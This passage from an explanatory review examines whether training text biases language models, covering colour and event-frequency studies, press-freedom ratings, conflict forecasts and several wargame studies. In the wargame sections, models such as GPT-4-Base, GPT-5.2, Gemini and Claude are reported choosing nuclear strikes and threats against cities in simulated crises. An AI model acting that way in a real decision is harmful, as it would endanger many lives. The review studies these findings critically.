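| 8 billion parameters | 44% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 62 billion | 58% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 540 billion | 65% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the phrase counts. On objects with a single typical colour, the largest PaLM got 81% right and the largest GPT-3 got 82%, compared with 44% for the phrase counts. This is strong evidence that a large model does not have to repeat the most common phrase.

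That result is weaker evidence that size alone removes the bias, because the largest PaLM got only 43% of all the objects right without the examples. Five worked examples make a prompt look like a quiz about typical colours, and a banana is probably much more likely to be yellow in a quiz than in a story or recipe. Liu and colleagues suggested that the word "most" in their prompt might have a similar effect, since writers may seldom use it with an unusual colour. They also noted that counts of two- and three-word phrases miss longer passages that state the colour explicitly. In each case, the model would still be following the text, but a more relevant part of it.

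Events are harder for language models to judge than colours. *Event knowledge in large language models*, first released in 2022 and later revised to include newer models, tested which sentence in each of 1,215 pairs a model rated as more probable. The five models almost always rated "The teacher bought the laptop" above "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was much less likely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The failure hypothesis concerns this harder kind of distinction, because a crisis can end in either war or talks. However, the test only measured which event a model rated as more likely, so a model could pass every time and still have the wrong base rate.

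### What larger models can and cannot recover

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that size does not solve the problem. They studied vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. People who write captions leave out what a viewer can see or doesn't need to know. They write "a cat and a dog", and hardly ever "a cat to the left of a dog" or "there are no parrots". Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion, actually described where things were in relation to each other. The word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

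They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, trained on different amounts of data. More computing power did not improve the models' answers about position or before and after. It helped very slightly with negation and somewhat more with counting, which is more common in captions. On questions about position, five sizes of the model scored between 26% and 31%, where guessing would give 25%.

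The contents of the training data explain how the two results fit together. Kamath and colleagues set colour aside as an easier case because it carries over from one object to another. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from millions of captions and apply it to something new. Scenes before a game and before an exam look nothing alike, and captions seldom mention that timing. A larger model can make better use of scattered evidence, but only if someone wrote that evidence down.

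The paper's title is still too strong. Some of the closed models in the same study did very well, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.5% of the questions about position right. Their developers don't disclose the training data, so the reason could be either size or better data. The best score on negation was only 65%, but all of these models are now old.

Kamath and colleagues also showed that writers will supply the missing information when asked. They had people caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With a standard dataset's instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation, compared with 52% when the instructions asked for negations. In a small follow-up on counting, further training on data with many counting examples raised one model's score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

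It is unclear whether a model can infer from other text that a crisis ended quietly. Two governments that trade, exchange students and hold routine annual meetings leave plenty of text from which a model could infer that they are not at war. But a border incident that both sides dropped after a week may leave no text at all. A larger model might therefore get the overall frequency of war about right and still overestimate how often a border incident leads to one.

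### Tests on newer text models

Improved text models still had difficulty with unlikely events. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and again found that the models separated typical events from impossible ones better than from unusual ones. The researchers then made the test harder by using impossible sentences with closely related words. No model did better than chance, and some did worse. The models tended to give "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than "by the explorer", since brakes have more to do with cars. Smaller models often did better than larger ones.

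These sentences are very artificial, and the test used raw sentence probabilities from base models. It shows that an association between words can outweigh the plausibility of an event, but not that a current assistant would judge it plausible for brakes to write parking tickets. A model's internal state may also hold more information than its word predictions reveal. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found a direction in models' internal representations that separates probable from improbable events, and positions along it matched people's judgments of likelihood very well. However, those judgments are not base rates, and the news people read may skew them too.

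Colour bias also persists in some newer models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined a technique in which a model describes its own internal representations in words. In four Llama and Qwen models, a larger gap between the training frequencies of colours made a biased description more likely. When the gap increased by one standard deviation, the odds of bias were multiplied by 5.7 to 9.3. But the gap only weakly predicted which individual answers would be biased, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

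*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed recent account of how corpus frequency misleads a model. In its theory, a prompt activates competing associations, each with a starting weight set by how often it occurred in the training text. In the paper's example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances and walking appear together so often in text, even though the person needs to bring the car.

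The paper's main theorem is, roughly, that a model prefers the wrong answer when that answer's association is common enough compared with the right one's. The proof assumes that nothing in the prompt shifts the balance between the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A more general version allows the prompt to shift the balance by a limited amount, which a large enough advantage in frequency still outweighs. The arithmetic is the same as in the warning sign example, where good evidence could not make up for a bad starting point.

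Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. Given only the two names to choose from, models picked the wrong scientist between 2.5% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 37% of the time (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning). Ignorance often didn't explain the errors, since in 61% of the mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low reasoning setting, the model answered both relevant factual questions correctly when asked separately. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

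Hu and colleagues checked whether models simply favour whatever they have read most about. Every model chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous, and 13.5% otherwise. Perhaps a famous person's many biographies also give a model more facts with which to rule that person out. Hu and colleagues suspect that particular links, such as the one between a scientist and a prize, cause the errors. They could not see the models' training data, so they could not measure the frequencies on which their theory depends.

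A study of press freedom comes closer to the question of bad news. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six chat models' ratings of 180 countries with the experts' scores in the World Press Freedom Index, which runs from 0 to 100. On average, all six models rated countries below the index, by amounts ranging from about 6 points for DeepSeek to 17 for ChatGPT. Even DeepSeek rated 71% of the countries below the index. The gap was largest for the countries with the freest press.

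Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries can report attacks on the press, while censors elsewhere suppress such reports. The reporting ratio in the odds formula would then be higher for Norway than for North Korea, and a model that took the text at face value would underrate Norway more. But a model that avoided high scores for any reason would also underrate the freest countries most. Five of the six models also rated their developers' home countries more favorably than their general pattern predicted, which Loaiza and colleagues attribute partly to post-training.

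An open corpus would allow a better test. Researchers could count its reports of press-freedom violations in each country, compare the counts with an independent record of violations, and check whether a model most underrates the countries with the most reports per recorded violation. The same comparison would also be useful for war, since the errors in models' conflict forecasts vary by country.

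## Simulated crises: do models escalate, and why

Researchers test which actions a model chooses in a crisis by casting it as a government or its adviser, describing a dispute, and offering moves that range from diplomacy to nuclear attack. In every main experiment, at least some models escalated. How often they did so varied greatly with the model, the rules of the game and even the language of the prompt. Only one of these experiments also had people play the same game.

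### Eight nations, fourteen days

Rivera and colleagues used models that are long out of date, but later researchers still build on their design. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight invented nations, which were named after colours and loosely resembled real countries. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to keep it. On each of 14 turns, every nation wrote its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It could also send as many messages as it liked. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for everyone before the next turn. The prompt described the consequences as real and did not mention a simulation.

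The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination. One scenario was neutral, one began after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. Every action earned points for severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. The escalation score is the average total per nation per turn. These are the results for the neutral scenario, with a rough number of actions per game (messages included) that follows from the published counts and percentages:

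| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Escalation score | Actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 | 760 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 | 580 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 | 570 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 | 240 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 | 290 |

The score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as on how violent they are. Fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. GPT-4 committed no violence in these games, yet it scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took many more actions, and more than half of its score must have come from posturing.

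GPT-3.5 escalated most steeply, with its average escalation score rising from 10.2 at the start of the neutral games to 26.0 at the end. The average score rose in every other group of games too, but most of these increases were small enough to be due to chance. The arms build-up was more consistent, as every model kept adding to its military strength in every scenario, even though disarmament was an available action and increased political stability in the game.

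The opening scenario made little difference. GPT-3.5's average escalation score was 20.9 in the neutral scenario and 21.9 after an invasion. This may be because some nations had conflicting goals from the start, even in the neutral games. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look closely enough at games without such conflicts.

GPT-4-Base matters most for the hypothesis because it was the only base model in the experiment. If writing about escalation skews a model during pretraining, the effect should be easiest to see before post-training. GPT-4-Base took about 20 nuclear actions per game, while GPT-4, which had been through post-training, took none in any scenario. This fits the conjecture that the escalation literature contributed, but there are other possible explanations. Base models follow instructions poorly, and a model choosing at random from a list of 27 actions would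 pick any given one about 4% of the time. GPT-4-Base also had no record of past actions because its prompt had no room for one, though the researchers found that changes to the prompt made no significant difference.

The reasons GPT-4-Base gave for its attacks don't sound much like strategic theory. One ended "We have it! Let's use it." That could easily come from an online comment, and web pages probably made up far more of the training data than writing on nuclear strategy did.

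### The same crisis with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares models directly with national security experts, who played the same wargame separately. The first version of the paper covered 107 experts, and a fuller version covers 214, in 48 teams.

The players advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, Chinese militia boats had crowded around an American carrier group, and the players decided when the ships could fire and how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each wrote out the discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then its decisions, in 80 games for each version of the set-up.

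GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Some of the differences were towards restraint, since all three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the new weapon, though only for automated targeting, and after the misfire all three were more likely to increase domestic weapons production.

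Other papers sometimes simplify this result. *AI Arms and Influence*, for example, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggression as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. By this measure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they decided directly. Writing out a discussion first made them more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts. Only GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer.

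The clearest sign that the models lean towards escalation is what they did after a peaceful first move. Teams of experts that de-escalated in the first move still took aggressive action in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. With only 48 teams of experts, the gap between the experts and GPT-4 could easily be chance.

Some of the models' behaviour was odd. The president's instructions included avoiding escalation, yet they made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, perhaps because protecting American lives came first on the list. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's choices. The imaginary players also rarely disagreed with each other, even when the researchers asked them to. These models were evidently poor at simulating people,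 so their choices may be weak evidence of how a model would act on its own behalf.

Even if a model chose every action that national security experts chose, writing about how wars start could still have skewed it. The experts have also read a great deal of that writing, and if it makes them more hawkish, the model could share their skew.

### How a game can reward escalation

*AI Arms and Influence* reports much more extreme behaviour from newer models. Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move and announced an intention. Each then secretly chose one of 30 options, which did not have to match the announcement. Eight of the options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The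 mildest option chosen was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times, in about 7% of choices.

In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the line that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike was clearly high but may be somewhat lower than 95%, because a leader could cross the line without firing anything. Payne ranked the options with numbers that the models couldn't see and set the line at 450, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities. Claude's highest move was 850 in 10 of its 14 games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

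Several rules made restraint expensive:

- The side that chose the more extreme option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A leader who made a concession while the other side pressed on would lose ground, and the game gave no points for keeping the peace.
- Threats against cities earned less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Whether or not the models worked this out, it made crossing that line more profitable.
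- In 12 of the games, the side with more territory at a fixed deadline won. A player who was slightly behind on the last turn had no later chance to recover.
- Accidents could only make things worse. Whenever a leader chose a nuclear option, even a mere signal, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. The other side saw the harsher move without learning that it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games, and accidents caused both of the strategic wars that GPT-5.2 started.

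The briefings added to the pressure. In one scenario, leaders learned that allies would abandon them if they backed down. In another, they read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that escalated there was following its briefing's recommendation.

GPT-5.2 responded most strongly to these conditions. It crossed the tactical line in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. The two groups also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. A fixed tendency to escalate cannot explain the change, because the model was the same in both groups.

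Payne points out that the rules do not explain everything either. They put pressure on every player, but the models responded differently. In the scenario about wavering allies, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A game between Claude and Gemini in the same scenario reached threats against cities within 16 turns.

Payne also wonders whether the models treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable because Cold War strategists often wrote about them that way. He gives other possible explanations, including that a model feels no fear. The experiment can't distinguish between them, and 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about any one model.

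### Red, Blue and the order to win

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had read the earlier papers and expected their AI players to escalate. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

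The two analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Red and Blue again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

In League and Dawson's games, more weapons did not lead to nuclear war, but a new objective apparently did. They suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than from the model's disposition or, as Panda and Reddie argue, its training text. They caution that they ran each version only a few times and that their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's players had a menu of moves and a definition of victory, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

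Red was also ordered to get a settlement on its own terms, which left little room for compromise if Blue refused. Red might have pursued a different objective peacefully, such as ending the dispute with acceptable losses. The result may therefore depend on the kind of goal a player has and how literally the model takes it.

Their proposed experiment with a single fixed model would compare four versions of the game:

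| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | Like League and Dawson's first two games | Like their final game |
| Players choose from a menu | Not yet tried in these studies | Closest to Payne's games |

If nuclear use rose in both versions with set goals, the goals would be the likely cause. If it rose in both versions with a menu, the likely cause would be the menu, perhaps because listing a nuclear strike makes it look like a normal move. Nuclear use might also rise only in the version with both set goals and a menu. If the few hundred runs included 75 of each version, two versions with the same true rate of nuclear use would seldom differ by more than about 16 percentage points by chance. The experiment could therefore detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

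More runs of one model would make the result more precise, but they would not remove any bias specific to that model or show whether the result holds for others. League and Dawson want to repeat the tests on other models later and to compare AI players with people and with mathematically optimal play.

### Different models, different countries

Benchmarks avoid some of the problems of long games by asking a model for a single decision and repeating the question many times. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They put different countries into the same scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to seven models.

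Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The larger Llama 3.1 70B, also in the study, was not among the most escalatory models. Meta presumably trained both Llama models on much the same text, so it is hard to attribute the difference between them to the text alone. All seven models tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

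Jensen and Reynolds work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In its summary for policymakers, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, they and a colleague write that the differences between countries reflect "the underlying training data", but they did not examine any training data. The summary also reports that every model strongly preferred cooperation, and attributes this to how often historical texts discuss Western-led institutions. An explanation that fits escalation and cooperation equally well is hard to test unless someone first counts the texts and uses the counts to predict the result.

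The team's newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, is larger and more informative. It has 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording produces 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

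The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended actual nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all, at 58%. Readers would miss this combination if the models were simply ranked from peaceful to aggressive.

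The answers also varied between runs, so a single run would be a poor guide to any of these models. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts accounted for 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, so much of its apparent aggression came from inconsistency.

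A rate per answer looks lower than a rate per game even when the behaviour is the same. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two leaders choosing each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would still include it. That is half of Payne's figure, but it makes the contrast between "under 2%" and "95%" less surprising.

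The results for individual countries partly contradict the earlier benchmark. Models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31%) and least often when advising the United States (10%), whereas the older models had recommended more force to the United States than to Russia or China. The two studies tested different models and offered different kinds of force, so both results could be right. But an explanation based on training data would have to account for why advice to the United States was relatively forceful in one study and relatively restrained in the other.

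Some of the differences arise because the models learned true facts about a country and used them. In a sample of responses that experts read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Training text can therefore change a recommendation without skewing it, and the benchmark's developers warn that differences between countries are not necessarily bias.

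Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had smaller effects than changing the country. The share of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models.

The scenarios are also a selected sample. Their writers drew partly on academic work about nuclear crises and partly on large collections of crises and military disputes. They removed the historical names and details, but the situations still come from disputes that scholars considered worth studying. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 15% of these scenarios would not necessarily do so in 15% of all disputes. The scenarios may also read like the literature they came from, and so trigger expectations that a model learned from it.

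Nobody has collected human answers to the same questions, so it is unclear whether 8% or 23% is high. Choosing each of the five options equally often would give 40%. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

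### The same game in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, comes closest to comparing different bodies of writing. Touchent gave nine models the same short game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised Alpha, which was competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. Nine rounds had already taken place, Alpha had armed its nuclear weapons, and the model chose only the final move.

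Beta had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win. It did not mention civilians or morality. In one scenario Alpha was losing badly, in another the sides were level, and in another Alpha was winning easily and had no need to launch. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which a model launched, in English and then in Japanese:

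| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

Four other models (Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in most runs regardless of language. The launch rates mean little, because Touchent set up the task as an academic board game with one obviously winning move, and people might launch too. But changing the language shouldn't matter when the rules stay the same, and for some models it had a large effect.

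Touchent then varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, using Claude Sonnet in the scenario where Alpha was already winning. The reasoning language had a much larger effect. The model launched in 93% of runs when both were English and in 80% when only the prompt was Japanese. The rate was 37% when the prompt was English but the model was told to reason in Japanese, and 7% when both were Japanese. The instruction to reason at length in English also raised the rate, which had been 40% for the English prompt without it.

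In Japanese, Claude often brought up moral duty and the deaths of millions, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may be the source. Japanese has a family of words for people and things that survived the bomb, including pianos, trams and trees, and several of these words have Japanese Wikipedia articles with no English counterpart. If this is right, a model's choices can depend on which part of its training text a prompt calls up. That would be important support for the wider hypothesis, because both runs use the same model.

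The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Touchent could not inspect the models' training data. In 8,646 samples of reasoning, the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared once. French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 0% when Alpha was winning, although France has no comparable history of being bombed. In the level scenario, French made almost no difference. Claude Opus translated the prompts, which could have introduced differences, but translation can't explain why an English prompt had such different results when the model reasoned in Japanese. Post-training may also affect a model differently in different languages.

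### What is left for training data to explain

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. As an adviser in the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. In Touchent's game, it launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario. In Payne's tournament, it always crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use when it faced a deadline, but rarely did otherwise. Its training was the same in all three studies, so most of this variation must come from the tasks. Any explanation of the high rates based on the strategy literature also has to account for the low ones.

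The literature may still have an influence. A model might have learned about both restraint and escalation, and the task might determine which it draws on. A prompt about rival powers, deadlines and credibility resembles a text on nuclear strategy much more than a request for ordinary diplomatic advice does. The rules of a game and the training text would then jointly shape the result, and changing either could change it.

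League and Dawson give a small example of a model apparently following the written record instead of the situation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They propose to study this by starting with accurate historical scenarios and changing the facts a little at a time until the model stops repeating history. Running the same test on crises that ended peacefully would be especially useful. If a model followed the record of famous wars long after the facts had changed, but quickly abandoned the record of peaceful crises, it would be skewed towards failures.

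Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because developers change the training text, model size and post-training together. GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models in Rivera's games and GPT-4 was among the least violent, though both came from OpenAI and had probably trained on many of the same books and articles. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4-Base is more useful, but it mainly shows the effects of post-training.

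None of these experiments varied the training text, so they can't measure how much the literature contributes. Researchers who trained the pair of models needed to test the Rivera conjecture could also have both play League and Dawson's four versions. If the two models behaved differently in every version, that would suggest the literature has a general effect. If they differed only when a player had orders to win, both explanations would be partly right.

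## Conflict forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts are easier to judge than wargames, which have no correct answer. A nuclear strike in a wargame may reflect the rules as much as the model's predictions. But if a model predicts that violence in Mali will rise next month, researchers can check a month later whether it did. Over hundreds of cases, they can compare how often the model predicted a rise with how often violence rose.

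### Scoring a forecaster

In a hypothetical set of 100 border disputes, 20 turn violent. A forecaster warns of violence in 50 of the disputes and is right about 15. Precision is the share of warnings that came true (15 of 50, or 30%). Recall is the share of violent disputes that were forecast (15 of 20, or 75%). F1, a common score that combines the two, is twice the number of correct warnings divided by the sum of all warnings and violent disputes, which here is 30/70, or 0.43. Predicting violence every time takes no skill, yet it gives perfect recall and an F1 of 0.33.

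Measuring calibration requires probabilities. Suppose the forecaster put the chance of violence at 60% in the 50 disputes with a warning and at 10% in the rest. Only 30% of the first group turned violent, so those forecasts were twice as high as they should have been. In the second group 10% did, exactly as forecast. The average forecast was 35% and the real rate was 20%, so the forecaster overpredicted violence by 15 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. This forecaster scores 0.195, which is worse than the 0.16 someone would score by forecasting 20% for every dispute.

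A yes-or-no forecast doesn't show the probability behind it. An aid agency that is anxious to avoid missing a famine may issue a warning even when the chance is only 20%. It would then issue far more warnings than there are famines, without overestimating the risk.

### Twenty-two countries

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether conflict would escalate in 22 countries and compared the answers with records of deaths. A case counted as an escalation if deaths over 30 days exceeded 130% of the country's recent level. The models received only the country's name and the dates. Both are old, with training data that ends in late 2023, but their age helps here because nearly all of the 660 test cases are later, so the outcomes could hardly have been in the training data.

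Nemkova also divided the number of English-language news articles about each country's conflicts by the number of recorded conflict events. Israel had 63.9 articles per event and Myanmar had 0.29, a 224-fold difference before rounding. The table groups the countries by this ratio. For comparison, it includes a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that made predictions from eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether the trend was rising, but not from which country it was. The numbers of predicted escalations were calculated from the published precision and recall, so they may be off by a few.

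| Articles per event | Cases | Actual escalations | Predicted by Llama | Predicted by GPT-4o | Predicted by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 (7 countries) | 210 | 53 (25%) | 210 (100%) | 145 (69%) | 117 (56%) |
| 2 to 10 (11 countries) | 330 | 74 (22%) | 211 (64%) | 128 (39%) | 117 (35%) |
| Over 10 (4 countries) | 120 | 5 (4%) | 35 (29%) | 0 (0%) | 22 (18%) |
| All | 660 | 132 (20%) | 456 (69%) | 273 (41%) | 256 (39%) |

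Llama predicted escalation in every case from the least covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the most covered countries and so missed all five that occurred there. The regression had the best overall F1 (0.402, against 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o). Predicting escalation every time would have matched GPT-4o's score.

Llama predicted more than three times as many escalations as occurred, which on its face is strong evidence of overprediction. The regression also predicted nearly twice as many as occurred, though it was not trained on any books about war. Nemkova had set it to give escalations and non-escalations equal weight in training, although non-escalations were about four times as common. GPT-4o's total is barely higher than the regression's, so it may only mean that the model answers "yes" even at a fairly low probability of escalation.

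The comparison was also unequal, because the regression had recent data on deaths while the models had nothing that could distinguish a calm month from a dangerous one. Without such information, a forecaster can do little but give the same answer for a country every time, and Llama mostly did. It predicted escalation in all 30 cases for 13 countries, in none for five, and in some for the other four. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories rather than forecasting. Still, Llama's fixed answer was wrong for many countries. Every country escalated in fewer than half of its cases, so a model using "yes" to mean "more likely than not" should have answered "no" throughout.

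The forecasts for Myanmar suggest a possible reason for the errors. Both models predicted escalation there in all 30 cases, and it happened in three. Under Nemkova's definition, deaths have to rise above their recent level, so a long war with a steady death toll does not count as an escalation. The models may have answered the easier question of whether the country was at war. If so, they misread the task, and their errors do not show a bias toward predicting that wars will get worse.

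### Does more coverage mean more predicted war?

In Nemkova's results, both models predicted escalation most often where there were the fewest articles per event. The simplest version of the failure hypothesis implies the opposite, that a model trained on more writing about a country's wars should predict more war there.

The odds formula allows for this because it depends on the share of the text that describes failures, not the amount. Much of the English-language writing about the Central African Republic may concern war, while writing about Israel or Poland also covers elections, technology, films and food. A model could then associate the Central African Republic with violence much more strongly despite being trained on less text about it. This is an inference, because Nemkova did not measure what share of the writing about each country concerns war and had no access to either model's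 training data.

The ratio also complicates the comparison because it divides articles by conflict events, so countries with more fighting tend to get lower ratios. Poland counts as heavily covered partly because it had almost no conflict events. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study, but its 266,664 events put it in the middle group. Llama predicted escalation in all 30 Ukrainian cases. It also predicted escalation in every case for Israel, which had the highest ratio, though only one of those cases escalated. Part of the apparent effect of low coverage may therefore come from the amount of fighting.

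The least covered countries escalated about six times as often as the most covered ones, so a good forecaster would also predict more escalation there. News counts are a rough stand-in for training data because they leave out books, scholarship and most writing in local languages.

None of the seven least covered countries in the study was at peace, so it would help to add peaceful countries that receive little coverage, such as Malawi. If a model predicted escalation in Malawi too, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the model would at least be distinguishing countries with wars from those without, and researchers could then check in an open corpus whether its errors correlate with the share of text about war.

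### How easily the predictions change

Nemkova repeated the test with three monthly counts of conflict events added to each prompt. Llama's predicted escalations fell from 456 to about 201, and GPT-4o's fell from 273 to about 154. The actual total was 132. The differences between the groups of countries also nearly disappeared, with Llama predicting escalation in 33% of cases from the least covered countries and 29% from the most covered.

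This did not improve the forecasts. Llama's correct warnings fell from 110 to 42, and GPT-4o's fell from 68 to 24. Only about 16% of GPT-4o's warnings came true, which is worse than picking cases at random. A forecaster can predict the right number of escalations but put most of them in the wrong months, so an accurate total does not show that a model understands the conflicts.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, August 2026) reports a related experiment with much more evidence in the prompt. It covered 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, of which 65 escalated within 14 days. The models received conflict statistics, social and economic indicators, and the output of two conventional forecasting programs. GPT-4o predicted escalation in only about six cases and correctly identified one of the 65 that escalated. In the coverage study, where it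 was given only the names and dates, it had predicted escalation in 83 of 150 cases from the same five countries.

Nemkova and Indukuri then had the models review their forecasts in several ways, to test the parts of the method separately. In one version, a program picked a type of uncertainty at random and gave the model a matching instruction, such as to compare the sources or put more weight on recent evidence. GPT-4o's recall rose from 1.5% to 60%, and its F1 from 0.028 to 0.345.

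The varied instructions mostly seem to have made GPT-4o more likely to predict escalation, though Nemkova and Indukuri treat the result as evidence that such instructions improve forecasts. GPT-4o now predicted escalation in about 161 of the 310 cases. About 24% of those cases escalated, compared with 21% of all cases. Predicting escalation in every case would have scored 0.347. Llama did somewhat better, scoring 0.379 when it chose the type of uncertainty itself, but the margin of error on that score includes 0.347.

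Across these tests, GPT-4o predicted escalation in 55%, 2% and 52% of cases from the same five countries. The time windows differed, but not by enough to explain these swings. If training on writing about war biased GPT-4o toward predicting escalation, the bias was weak enough that changing the prompt could remove it or bring it back.

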